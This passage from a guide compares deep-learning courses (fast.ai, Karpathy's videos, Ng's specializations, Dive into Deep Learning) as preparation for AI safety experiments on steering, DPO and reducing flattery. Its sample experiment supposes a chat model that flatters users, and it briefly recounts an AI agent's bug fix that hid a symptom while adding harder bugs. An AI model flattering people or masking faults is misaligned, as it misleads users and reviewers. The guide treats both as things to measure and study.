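
The course prepares students best for fine-tuning. After lesson 4, they have loaded a pretrained language model, split text into tokens, chosen a batch size and a learning rate, and watched a validation score during training. They have not formatted conversations with a chat model's special markers, restricted the loss to the answer tokens, or used LoRA. They also haven't generated answers with a model and scored them, which is half of the flattery experiment. A graduate could learn these things from a tutorial, since the training loop would be familiar.

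A graduate of part 1 would recognise two pieces of the DPO loss, the negative logarithm from cross-entropy and the logistic function from lesson 5, where it is called sigmoid. The notation would be harder, because Howard deliberately avoids formulas. When he introduces the Pearson correlation coefficient, he leaves out the equation because, he says, it doesn't show how the measure behaves. Instead he plots housing data at correlations of 0.68, 0.43 and 0.34, then shows that removing about seven unusual districts raises the 0.43 to 0.68. This gives students a better sense of the measure than the equation would, but no practice in reading equations. Part 2 provides that practice, since Howard explains how to read research papers and the class implements many of them. Those papers are mostly about generating images, and neither part's announced contents include reinforcement learning, so the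 derivation behind DPO would still be new.

The course is weakest as preparation for steering. Students learn what activations are and how to multiply matrices, which is enough to follow the arithmetic of a steering vector. But part 1 doesn't cover a transformer's internals or how to change its activations while it generates text. Part 2 students build attention themselves and should find PyTorch's hooks easy to learn after writing their own training library, but thirty hours on image generation is an indirect way to prepare for a steering experiment on GPT-2 Small.

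### What the course does well, and what it costs

Howard is unusually good at teaching people to distrust their own results. The fastai library will not train a model without a validation set, and in lesson 4 he spends a long time on how to choose one. He describes a competition to detect distracted drivers in which none of the people in the test photographs appeared in the training data. Entrants who validated on a random sample of their photographs had the same drivers in both sets, so their validation scores were too high. In a competition to identify fish, many models had learned to recognise the boats, because certain boats caught certain fish. Howard splits the lesson's patent data at random to keep things simple, and tells the class so.

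The flattery experiment avoids the same problem only if some of its test prompts, such as those about business plans, cover subjects that are not in the training set.

Howard also warns about trying too many things. Someone who tests two models a day for three months has tested 180, and a few will look good on the validation set by luck. The remedy is a second held-out set, kept unused until the end. If the model fails on it, he advises starting again. Similarly, a student who steers GPT-2 Small at each of its 12 layers with five strengths has made 60 attempts, and needs to check the best one on fresh prompts before trusting it.

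The other argument for the course is that it motivates students. They put a model of their own on the web by the end of lesson 2, and some people need a result like that to keep going. The course's site, *Practical Deep Learning*, includes the story of Isaac Dimitrovsky, who had played with machine learning for a couple of years without really understanding it until part 1 made it "click". He went on to win an international competition on scoring joint damage in X-rays. Howard picked the testimonials, and they don't include people who gave up.

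Nanda and Smith call fast.ai a good introduction but "a fair bit more effort than is necessary", and suggest one of Karpathy's videos as the efficient alternative. They were writing for future interpretability researchers, who need only a rough grounding in general machine learning before they study transformers closely. Their verdict also seems right for language model work in general. Only one of the eight lessons in Howard's announcement is about language, and those on web deployment, random forests, recommendation systems and image convolutions have little bearing on safety experiments. Someone who likes Howard's teaching could watch lessons 1, 3, 4 and 5, about six hours of video, and miss little that the three tasks require. The full course makes more sense for a programmer who has never trained a model and finds it discouraging to start with components.

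Advisers used to rate the course higher. The careers reading for the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals programme, an introductory course on alignment, combined an excerpt from Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* with a list of next steps. One step was to take a machine learning course, and the list gave fast.ai as the "default option", ahead of Google's crash course, Stanford's 2017 computer vision course and Hilton's curriculum.

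### What fast.ai has done since

In November 2024 fast.ai joined Answer.AI, the company where Howard now works. Howard (2024) explains the change of direction in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*. In 2016, he writes, making AI accessible meant teaching people to train models, but chatbots have since made it accessible to people who know nothing about training, much as the iPhone brought the internet to people who had never heard of its protocols. His point is fair for the general public, but alignment researchers are among those who still need to know how training works.

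The new course, How to Solve It With Code, teaches programming with AI assistance. Students write a line or two, ask the AI for the next small piece and check it before going on, so that they understand everything they build. The first class began that November and sold out within a day. A second started in November 2025 on a purpose-built platform called Solveit.

Both founders have also written against handing whole programs over to AI. In Howard's *Build to Last* (2025), the software engineer Chris Lattner describes a senior colleague who let an AI agent fix a bug. The change made the symptom disappear, but it was so wrong that merging it would have added several harder bugs. Rachel Thomas's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) compares generating large amounts of unread code to playing a slot machine that celebrates small losses as wins. It cites a study by METR, an organisation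 that measures AI abilities, in which developers using AI tools believed they were working 20% faster but were 19% slower. METR tested the tools of early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may well have gone, but the finding that developers misjudged their own speed by so much is harder to dismiss.

Their worry applies to the steering exercise. A coding agent can write the whole script in a minute, but only a student who knows what the code should do will catch a silent mistake such as the padding error.

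The deep learning course itself is still out of date. In July 2026 its site still offered the 2022 recordings of part 1 and advertised the 2023 part 2 as new. At the end of part 2, in *Lesson 25*, Howard said the class had one piece of Stable Diffusion left to build, the component that represents the text prompt, and that the next part of the course would cover it along with language processing. The site lists no such part, so the course's only language lesson predates ChatGPT.

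## Karpathy's Neural Networks: Zero to Hero

Andrej Karpathy's free video series, Neural Networks: Zero to Hero, teaches in the opposite order to fast.ai. It starts with the derivative of a function of one number and ends with a working reproduction of GPT-2. From the second video on, students work only with language models. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and recorded most of the series in the months after he left.

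Karpathy argues that language models are an excellent place to learn deep learning, even for people who will later work on images, because most of the material transfers. Most safety researchers study language models, so this transfer matters less to them. He lists solid Python and introductory mathematics, such as derivatives and the Gaussian distribution, as prerequisites.

### The nine videos

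The eight videos on the course's syllabus run for about 14 and a half hours. The GPT-2 reproduction, which came out in June 2024 and isn't on the syllabus, adds another four.

| Video | Length | What students write |
|---|---|---|
| micrograd | 2 h 25 min | A program that computes gradients automatically, and a small network that learns with it |
| makemore 1: bigram model | 1 h 57 min | A model that predicts each character of a name from the one before, first by counting and then as a network |
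| makemore 2: multilayer network | 1 h 15 min | A network that looks at several previous characters, with separate training, development and test data |
| makemore 3: activations and batch normalization | 1 h 55 min | Better starting weights, a normalization layer, and plots that show whether training is healthy |
| makemore 4: manual backpropagation | 1 h 55 min | The gradient of every step in the network, without PyTorch's automatic version |
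| makemore 5: WaveNet | 56 min | A deeper network that merges neighbouring characters in stages |
| GPT | 1 h 56 min | A small transformer that generates imitation Shakespeare |
| Tokenizer | 2 h 13 min | A program that splits text into GPT's tokens and joins them up again |
| GPT-2 | 4 h | GPT-2 Small itself, with a fast training loop |

In the first video, students write a class for numbers that stores, with each result, the operation and inputs that produced it. The program then works backwards through these records, applying the chain rule at each step. It would find the derivative of 6 in the one-weight example automatically. Karpathy uses a bug in his first version to show that gradients must be added when a variable is used more than once. If $b = a + a$, the derivative of $b$ with respect to $a$ is 2, but code that overwrites the gradient each time $a$ appears gives 1.

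PyTorch also sums gradients, so a training loop must reset them before every step. If a student forgets, the gradients from old batches stay in the sum and PyTorch raises no error.

The fourth makemore video is the hardest, and it helps students read papers. One result students find is that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the right answer. In the pet-breed example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the first breed correct, the gradient is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model is most wrong, and the weighting in the DPO loss follows the same pattern.

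The third and fifth makemore videos matter less for language model work. The third covers batch normalization, which rescales each activation using the other examples in the batch, whereas transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector on its own. The fifth covers WaveNet, a design for generating audio. Someone short of time could skip the fifth video, but the third is worth watching for how Karpathy diagnoses a network that trains badly.

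### Counting pairs of letters

makemore reads a list of about 30,000 names and invents new ones. Its first version is a bigram model, which predicts the next character from the current one alone. There are 27 characters, the 26 letters and a dot that marks both the start and the end of a name. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a learner's summary, describes the whole model as a 27 by 27 table of how often each character follows each other one.

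Three names are enough to show the calculation. In *ava*, *eva* and *ada*, the letter *a* occurs five times, followed three times by the end of the name, once by *v* and once by *d*. Dividing by five turns the counts into probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model gives the name *ava* the probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.08,$$

where the factors are for starting with *a*, going from *a* to *v*, going from *v* to *a*, and ending after *a*. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of 0.08 divided by the four predictions, or about 0.63. The name *eda* has a probability of zero and an infinite loss, because *d* never follows *e* in the three names. Karpathy's remedy is to add a fake count of one to every cell in the table. The probability of *d* after *e* becomes 1/28, which contributes a loss of 3.33.

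A model that knows nothing should give each character a probability of 1/27. Its loss is

$$-\ln \tfrac{1}{27} = \ln 27 \approx 3.30.$$

Students can use this number to check whether their code works. An untrained network should start with a loss near 3.30, and one that stays there is learning nothing. On the full list of names, Karpathy's table of counts reaches a loss of about 2.45. In the third makemore video, his network starts with a loss above 27 because the random weights in its last layer are too large, so it makes confident wrong guesses before training. Shrinking those weights fixes the problem. A student who hadn't done the calculation would see the loss fall quickly from 27 and might think training was going well.

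Students then build the bigram model a second time as a network with a single 27 by 27 matrix of weights. The program applies softmax to the row for the current character, so the weights act as logarithms of counts. Gradient descent reaches almost the same loss as counting. This is a good way to learn what training does, because students already know the answer it should find. Counting quickly becomes impractical as the context grows. A table for three characters of context would need 19,683 rows, which is why the next video moves to a network.

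The same video contains the best lesson in the series on tensor shapes. To turn counts into probabilities, the program divides each row of the table by its sum. Suppose the counts are 1 and 3 in the first row and 4 and 4 in the second, so the sums are 4 and 8. The correct result is 0.25 and 0.75 in the first row, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. But if the student omits the `keepdim` option, PyTorch treats the two sums as a row instead of a column, and divides the first column by 4 and the second by 8. The first row becomes 0.25 and 0.375, which don't add up to 1, but PyTorch raises no error. Averaging over the wrong dimension in the steering exercise also gives wrong results without an error.

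### One attention head on three tokens

The transformer arrives in *Let's build GPT* (2023), in which Karpathy trains on about a megabyte of Shakespeare, one character at a time. He builds up attention gradually. In the first version each token's vector becomes the plain average of its own and all earlier ones, so the third token gives a weight of one third to each of the three. He writes this with loops, then as a matrix multiplication. Only then does he let the weights depend on the tokens themselves, and that is attention:

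$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

- $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold a query, a key and a value for each token, one token per row. The model gets them by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices that it learns.
- $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A large one means that the first token should draw heavily on the second.
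- $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length, which would let one token take nearly all the weight.
- $M$ is the mask, which is 0 for the current and earlier tokens and minus infinity for later ones.
- Softmax works on each row separately, so a token's weights add up to 1.

Here are three tokens with keys of length 2. The numbers are made up.

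| Token | Query | Key | Value | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | (0.33, 0.67) |
| sat | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.28 | (0.42, 0.86) |

For "sat", the dot products of its query with the three keys are 0, 2 and 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 0, 1.41 and 0.71, and exponentiating gives 1, 4.11 and 2.03. These add up to 7.14, so the weights are 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28. The output is 0.14 times the first value plus 0.58 times the second plus 0.28 times the third.

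Without the mask, "cat" would put a weight of 0.40 on "sat", the token the model is trying to predict at that position. The training loss would be very low, but the model would generate nonsense.

A transformer layer runs several of these heads in parallel and joins their outputs. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, and each outputs 64 numbers, so the joined output has 768 numbers, which is the width of the residual stream.

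### Reproducing GPT-2

The tokenizer video comes before the reproduction and explains where the 50,257 tokens come from. Byte pair encoding starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in its training text. OpenAI used 50,000 merges and added one special token to mark the end of a document. Karpathy traces a number of odd behaviours in language models to tokenization. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) turns the video into a book chapter with code, made on Solveit, the platform behind fast.ai's newer course.

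In *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*, Karpathy first loads OpenAI's released weights through Hugging Face's Transformers library. He then writes his own version of the model, in under 100 lines against roughly 2,000 in the library's file, and copies the weights into it. With matching sampling code, the two generate the same text, which is strong evidence that his version is right. Researchers use the same check when they reimplement a model.

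The central part of each layer is two lines:

```python
x = x + self.attn(self.ln_1(x))
x = x + self.mlp(self.ln_2(x))
```

Here `x` is the residual stream, `attn` is attention, `mlp` is the feed-forward network, and the two `ln` steps are layer normalization. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream itself, and GPT-2 moved normalization into the branches. Karpathy explains that addition passes the gradient unchanged to both of its inputs, so without normalization on the stream, the gradient from the loss flows directly back to the earliest layers.

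Then he discards OpenAI's weights and trains from random ones. He repeats the check from the bigram video with a larger vocabulary. Uniform guessing over 50,257 tokens would give a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.82, and his first loss is about 11. Next he trains repeatedly on one batch of 128 tokens until the loss is close to zero, because a model that can't memorise so few tokens has a bug.

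Shape errors turn up in this part too. The model's scores form an array of 4 sequences by 32 tokens by 50,257 possible next tokens. PyTorch's cross-entropy function doesn't support that shape, so Karpathy flattens the array to 128 rows. He also hits an error because his data is in the computer's ordinary memory and his model is on the GPU. `buf.to(device)` returns a copy of the tensor and leaves the original where it was, so the student has to write `buf = buf.to(device)`.

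Much of the rest covers how to speed up training. Lower-precision arithmetic, compiled code and a faster attention routine cut the time per training step from about 1,000 milliseconds to 96, and rounding the vocabulary size up to 50,304 cuts it to 93. Karpathy estimates that the reproduction takes about an hour and $10 of rented computing. Few safety experiments need these techniques, but they can save money for anyone who rents GPUs.

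### The three sample tasks after the series

Zero to Hero prepares students better for steering than fast.ai does. Students know which variable holds the residual stream because they wrote the code, and they can steer their own GPT-2 without hooks by adding the line `x = x + c * v` after the sixth layer. They still need to learn hooks or TransformerLens to work on models that other people wrote. The course covers padding only briefly, because Karpathy cuts his training text into chunks of equal length. Padding comes up in the GPT-2 video when he tests his model on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely of several endings to a passage. The endings differ in length, so his code pads the shorter ones and leaves the filler out of the score. When he plots some of GPT-2's weights and finds striking patterns, he remarks that people in mechanistic interpretability might enjoy working out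 what they mean, but he doesn't investigate them himself.

For the fine-tuning task, students have learned about the training loop, the learning rate and held-out loss, and have loaded pretrained weights. HellaSwag is the only evaluation they have seen. The series stops at pretraining, so it doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning on conversations or reinforcement learning. It also doesn't cover chat formats, LoRA or how to judge open-ended answers.

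Graduates will recognise the log-probabilities and the negative logarithm in the DPO loss, and they know how a gradient reaches the weights. The reference model, the KL divergence and the preference data would be new. Karpathy explains nearly everything in code, so his students get little more practice with printed equations than Howard's do.

Experimental design is the largest gap. Students never have to calculate a confidence interval in the nine videos. When they reproduce GPT-2, they can check the result against a published model. In the flattery experiment, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the student must choose the baseline, the number of prompts and the number of repeated runs.

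### Pace, and watching without typing

People who finish the series tend to be enthusiastic. In a Hacker News thread about it, one learner who had tried books, a Coursera course, a university class and fast.ai rated the series by far the best. People who gave up are less likely to post in such a thread.

Others have trouble keeping up. One computer science student wrote *A short-straight-visualized notebook course to build your own GPT* to break Karpathy's material into smaller steps with more pictures. The length also puts people off. In *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024), a short downes.ca notice of the last video, the writer was glad the video existed but doubted he would ever find time to work through it. *The Zero-to-Hero Lecture Arc*, a learner's reading map, warns that skipping ahead is risky because each video depends on the ones before. It allows about 30 hours for the series,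 which is more than the running time and probably closer to what a student who codes along would spend.

The more serious problem is that Karpathy writes code so fluently that watching him feels like understanding. Someone who only watches the videos learns roughly what a 3Blue1Brown viewer learns, but takes much longer. The usual reply, which is a good one, is that students must retype the code and then vary it. Useful variations include deleting the attention mask and leaving out `keepdim` or the gradient reset. Students should write down what they expect to happen before running each one. *Notes*, another learner's set of notebooks on the series, includes exercises with solutions.

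### nanochat and the unfinished course

In October 2025, Karpathy filled part of the gap in post-training with nanochat, a small but complete program for making a chatbot. It has about 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*) and includes tokenization, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and a web page for talking to the model. Four hours of training on eight GPUs, which rent for $24 an hour in total, produces a model that can just about hold a conversation.

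After pretraining, the original version had a stage Karpathy called midtraining, which used about 568,000 examples, mostly general conversations, with some multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on about 21,000 examples came next, followed by optional reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems. The flattery experiment needs two pieces of this code, one that marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, and one that restricts the loss to the assistant's tokens. The original pipeline had no preference training such as DPO.

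nanochat is code to read, though, with no step-by-step lectures to go with it, and it changes quickly. By the end of January 2026 Karpathy was deleting the midtraining stage, according to that month's notes in *nanochat*, so guides from 2025 no longer match. The same notes put the cost of a model as capable as the full-sized GPT-2 at $73, against about $50,000 in 2019. Students who want lectures on this scale of work can take Stanford's CS336, which goes further in the same direction.

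Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete GPT in 200 lines of plain Python, including its own gradient engine, tokenizer and optimizer. It has 4,192 parameters and trains on names in about a minute on a laptop, lowering the loss from 3.3 (again ln 27) to about 2.37. It works well as a test at the end of the series, since a student who can explain every line has understood the algorithm. *MicroGPT and Interactive Walkthrough*, a lab exercise by Karpathy and Graham, uses it in a university course on machine learning and security, before students go on to evaluate and audit AI systems.

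A proper sequel has not appeared. In July 2024 Karpathy founded Eureka Labs, a company that planned to pair a teacher's course materials with an AI assistant. Its first course was to be LLM101n, with 17 chapters, including one on supervised fine-tuning and LoRA and one on reinforcement learning and DPO. These chapters would have covered most of what Zero to Hero leaves out. Eureka Labs' *LLM101n* carries a notice that the course does not yet exist, and a June 2026 listing, Good First Issue's *karpathy repositories*, dated the last change to 1 August 2024. An independent author has since written lessons that follow the outline, also titled *LLM101n*.

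On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic. In the announcement, which Daring Fireball (2026) reprinted, he wrote that he planned to resume his education work "in time" but gave no date. VentureBeat took this to mean that the school was paused.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’* that Karpathy's new team will use Claude to speed up pretraining research. In March, Karpathy let a coding agent adjust a small model's training code for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut a larger model's training time by 11%. Agents can therefore do some of the tuning that takes up the middle of the GPT-2 video. But the agent had a clear number to improve, while a student running the flattery experiment first has to decide what to measure.

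## The DeepLearning.AI and Coursera specializations

Andrew Ng devotes much of his teaching to deciding what to measure. He is an adjunct professor at Stanford who co-founded the course platform Coursera and later founded DeepLearning.AI, which makes AI courses. His best-known courses are two specializations, Coursera's term for a series of courses that ends in a certificate.

### The two series

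Ng's first Coursera course introduced many programmers to machine learning. Its successor, the *Machine Learning Specialization*, came out in June 2022. Weights & Biases' *Andrew Ng's New Machine Learning Specialization Course Has Launched* presents it as an updated version that is much easier for beginners, and TechRepublic's *Coursera releases updated Machine Learning Specialization course* (2022) notes that it puts less emphasis on mathematics. The specialization has three courses, and Coursera suggests taking two months at ten hours a week. Students use NumPy for arrays, scikit-learn for older methods, and TensorFlow for neural networks. They cover linear and logistic regression, decision trees, clustering and recommendation systems, and finish with a small reinforcement learning project. Coursera's outline doesn't include language models.

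The *Deep Learning Specialization* is longer and harder. DeepLearning.AI lists 127 hours and 29 minutes of work, including 194 videos and 43 graded assignments. It expects students to know intermediate Python and recommends some knowledge of linear algebra and machine learning. The hours in the table come from the specialization's Coursera page, except those for the second course, which are the total minus the hours for the other courses.

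| Course | Hours | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Networks and Deep Learning | 25 | Logistic regression, backpropagation, a network written in NumPy |
| Improving Deep Neural Networks | about 22 | Starting weights, ways to reduce memorisation, optimizers such as Adam, TensorFlow |
| Structuring Machine Learning Projects | 7 | Test sets, metrics and error analysis |
| Convolutional Neural Networks | 36 | Image classification, object detection, face recognition |
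| Sequence Models | 37 | Recurrent networks, word vectors, attention, transformers |

A DeepLearning.AI Pro membership, which includes the graded assignments, costs $30 a month, or $25 a month with annual billing. A yearly subscription to Coursera's catalogue usually costs $399, though Coursera has advertised it for as little as $199.

DeepLearning.AI dates the last major revision to April 2021. The *[2021 Update] Deep Learning Specialization Change Log* (2021) records a move to TensorFlow 2 and a new final week on transformers. Coursera now tags Sequence Models with the skill "Large Language Modeling", but the first three of its four weeks mostly cover recurrent networks, and the transformer week predates ChatGPT by more than a year.

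### Filling in prepared code

The change log lists 26 graded notebooks, one of them on the transformer. In each, the instructors have already written most of the program. Students complete the marked gaps, usually a few lines at a time. An exercise in this style might look like this (the code is an illustration, not one of the course's own):

```python
def cost_and_gradient(w, b, X, Y):
    m = X.shape[1]              # number of examples
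    A = None                    # your code: predicted probabilities
    cost = None                 # your code: mean cross-entropy loss
    dw = np.dot(X, (A - Y).T) / m
    return dw, cost
```

The student replaces the first `None` with `sigmoid(np.dot(w.T, X) + b)` and the second with the negative average of $Y \log A + (1 - Y)\log(1 - A)$. When the student submits the function, an automatic grader runs it on small inputs and compares the results with stored answers.

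The graded notebooks are a good way to learn to turn an equation into array operations. Students see within seconds where they made a mistake, so a beginner doesn't spend an evening looking for a misplaced transpose. But the template already specifies the functions, array shapes, data split and metrics, so a student can pass all 26 notebooks without ever starting from an empty file. A grader's test would catch the padding mistake in the steering exercise immediately, but a new experiment doesn't come with that test.

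CourseVerdict's *DeepLearning.AI (Coursera)*, a collection of comments from Hacker News, includes one complaint that the exercises "do most of the thinking for you". Another commenter praises Ng's explanations but doubts that the specialization prepares anyone for a real data science job. Students can check whether they understand an exercise by closing the finished notebook and writing the same program again in a blank one.

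### Four error rates and the gaps between them

The third course, *Structuring Machine Learning Projects*, has no programming and is the most useful of the five for safety research. It consists of 24 videos and two quizzes, and students can take it on its own. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) covers much of the same material.

Ng's running example is a phone app that finds pictures of cats. The team trains its classifier on photographs from websites, but users upload darker, blurrier ones taken on phones. If the error rate is 1% on the training photographs and 10% on the users', the gap could arise because the users' photographs are new to the model or because they are of a different kind. In the lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions*, Ng separates these two causes by holding back a random slice of the training data, which he calls the training-dev set. It contains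 the same kind of photograph as the training set, but the model never trains on it.

A full analysis compares four error rates. Suppose people get 1% of the examples wrong and the model's results are as follows.

| Measured on | Error | Gap from the row above | Ng's name for the gap | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | | | |
| Training data | 7% | 6 points | Avoidable bias | A larger network or longer training |
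| Held-out data of the same kind | 10% | 3 points | Variance | More data, or methods that limit memorisation |
| Data from the target use | 12% | 2 points | Data mismatch | Training data closer to the target |

Human error serves as an estimate of the lowest achievable error. The model's training error is 6 points higher, so this team should work on the network before collecting more data. In the lecture, Ng uses the same three model errors with a human error of 4%. The avoidable bias is then 3 points, equal to the variance, so it is no longer clear which the team should do first.

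The last gap can also be negative. In another of Ng's examples, a speech recogniser gets 10% of held-out general speech wrong but only 6% of speech recorded in cars. Yet the car recordings are harder for people, who get 6% of them wrong but only 4% of general speech. The recogniser already matches human performance on the car recordings.

Ng admits he has no systematic fix for data mismatch. He suggests examining about 100 errors to find out how the target data differ from the training data, then collecting or synthesising training data that are more like the target data. For example, a team could add car noise to recordings from quiet rooms. He warns that an hour of noise repeated across 1,000 hours of speech may sound fine to a listener, but the model may overfit to that hour. Researchers who ask a chatbot to write 1,000 training examples from a single template run a similar risk.

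Ng says much less about chance. If each held-out set had 200 examples, the 95% interval for the 2-point gap would run from about −4 to 8 points, and separating the gap from zero would take about 1,900 examples in each set. He writes that 10,000 examples give a good chance of detecting an improvement from 90.0% to 90.1% accuracy. That is optimistic, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.42 points, four times the improvement, if the two results are treated as independent. Testing both classifiers on the same examples helps, but the difference would be distinguishable from chance only if they disagreed on no more than a couple of dozen of the 10,000. Ng says that he rarely finds significance tests useful for tracking interim progress, though he exempts academic papers. Skipping the tests makes sense for a product team that can test again next week, but less so for a safety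 researcher who publishes the difference.

### Reading an evaluation the same way

The method works for behaviour as well as accuracy. Suppose a student tries to train a model not to flatter, using honest answers to questions about poems. A judge model then marks each reply as flattering or not. The figures below are invented.

| Share of replies marked as flattering | Poems | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
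| Honest human reviewers | 3% | 3% |
| Original model, new prompts | 40% | 45% |
| Retrained model, training prompts | 4% | |
| Retrained model, new prompts | 5% | 22% |

The human row shows how often the judge mistakes an honest compliment for flattery, so nobody should expect a score much below 3%. The retrained model does almost as well on new poems as on the ones it trained on, so memorisation isn't the main problem. The main problem is the 17-point jump from new poems to business plans. A student who had measured only the 4% and the 22% might have written more poetry prompts, which would have helped little. The training did partly carry over, since flattery about business plans fell by about half from the original model's level.

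Ng's table also helps when a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data. The model's score on those questions counts as a training score, even if the benchmark is called a test set. Newly written questions of the same kind give the held-out score, and a much lower score on them suggests memorisation.

Safety researchers often have to go beyond Ng's advice. He tells teams to choose test data that match what their users will send, and to draw development and test data from the same source. He calls generalisation from one kind of data to another an important research problem, but warns that luck can have a large effect on the results. Researchers who train on poems and test on business plans are studying that problem deliberately, so they need several test topics and repeated training runs to tell a real pattern from chance. Ng's method also assumes that each reply is either right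 or wrong, but in research on flattery, deciding which replies are wrong may be the hardest part.

### The newer courses on post-training

DeepLearning.AI has added short courses on post-training, which the specialization leaves out. Ng announced one of them, Post-training of LLMs, on 9 July 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *New Course on Post-Training LLMs* (2025). Banghua Zhu, an assistant professor at the University of Washington, teaches the course, which covers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers during training and receives a reward for each. Students apply the methods to small models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, according to one learner's notes, *Post-training of LLMs*. The review *Post Training LLMs* calls the course a straightforward introduction and "pretty much exactly what I needed". The reviewer came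 away convinced that 1,000 good, varied examples are worth more than a million mediocre ones.

A longer course, Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning for LLMs: Intro to Post-training, followed in October 2025. Blockchain.News' *Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) identifies the teacher as Sharon Zhou, a vice president of AI at the chip company AMD. O'Reilly's *Sharon Zhou* describes the course as a complement to her forthcoming book on the subject. In practice, neither course requires the full specialization. Someone who has finished Karpathy's videos already knows how pretraining works and could start with Zhu's course.

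### The three sample tasks after the specializations

The Deep Learning Specialization offers some help with steering language models. In a Sequence Models notebook on bias in word vectors, students subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a gender direction, then remove its projection from words that ought to be neutral. Turner and colleagues built steering vectors from pairs of prompts in much the same way. Ng's distinction between optimizing and satisficing metrics also applies to steering. If a classifier must respond within 100 milliseconds, he would choose one with 92% accuracy that takes 95 milliseconds over one with 95% accuracy that takes 1,500. A student could likewise set a limit on disfluency and pick the steering strength with the highest happiness rating within that limit.

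The specialization doesn't teach students how to access the activations of a pretrained model. It also uses TensorFlow, while TransformerLens and most other tools for this work run on PyTorch, which *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells newcomers to learn. The ideas transfer easily to PyTorch, but some habits don't. For example, TensorFlow's GradientTape returns fresh gradients each time, so students never run into the PyTorch bug of forgetting to reset them.

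The second course gives a sound grounding in the learning rates and optimizers used in fine-tuning, and the third in judging the result. The only practice with pretrained transformers comes in two ungraded labs, one on finding names in a text and the other on answering questions from a passage. Every example in both labs has a known right answer. Zhu's course is much closer to the flattery experiment.

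Ng's courses prepare students to read a training loss better than Howard's or Karpathy's do. He writes out the equations and then has students code them, starting with the logistic function and binary cross-entropy, which together form the outer part of the DPO loss. Graduates would still have to learn about the reference model and KL divergence.

### Who should take them

The specializations suit people who have written a little Python but have never worked with data, particularly if they do better with deadlines and marked work. Those who don't know what regression is are better off starting with the Machine Learning Specialization. In DeepLearning.AI's forum, someone replying to the thread *I Just Enrolled... Is This Worth it?* lists six topics, including optimizers, gradient descent and transformers, and recommends the Deep Learning Specialization to anyone who knows three or fewer.

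The full Deep Learning Specialization will delay most programmers who are already comfortable with arrays. Its last two courses take 73 of the 127 hours, and one week of them covers transformers. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* and *Structuring Machine Learning Projects* together take about 32 hours and cover most of what the sample tasks require.

Published advice on entering AI safety, including the 2025 list from 80,000 Hours, says little or nothing about the certificates. Gabriel Mukobi's guide *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* counts bias, variance and error analysis among the core concepts of machine learning, so the specializations' content is relevant. But staff at seven organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and DeepMind, told Mukobi that the sign of a strong engineering candidate is the ability to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently.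 A certificate for completing prepared notebooks is weak evidence of that ability.

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* describes how Daniel Ziegler skipped this route. In January 2018 he was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. On the advice of Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, he and a housemate spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time. They read 20 to 30 papers and wrote their own implementations, and Ziegler spent only a little time reviewing the basics. OpenAI then hired him as an engineer on the safety team. Few newcomers start with his programming ability, and the field was much smaller in 2018.

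## Dive into Deep Learning as a main text

Howard and Karpathy give students little practice with printed equations, and Ng's notebooks come with most of the code already written. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Aston Zhang, Zachary Lipton, Mu Li and Alexander Smola, avoids both problems. It sets out an idea in words, then as an equation, then as complete code. Readers can open most sections as notebooks in a cloud service, then edit and run the code. The code is available in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MXNet (an older library). The whole book is free online, and Cambridge University Press prints the first 11 chapters.

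### What the authors set out to do

The preface to *Dive into Deep Learning* lists five aims: a free book, enough depth to start readers towards becoming applied machine learning scientists, runnable code, rapid updates, and a forum for questions. The book assumes modest knowledge of linear algebra, calculus, probability and Python, but none of machine learning. It teaches most concepts when readers need them for something practical, and often gives them a tool before explaining it fully.

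The order is closer to Karpathy's than to Howard's, since readers build linear models before deep ones, but they train something in almost every chapter. Dive into Deep Learning implements the basic components twice, first with little more than arrays and automatic differentiation, then in a shorter version with the library's ready-made layers. Each notebook has one working example, so that a researcher can copy it and modify it.

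### How old the text is

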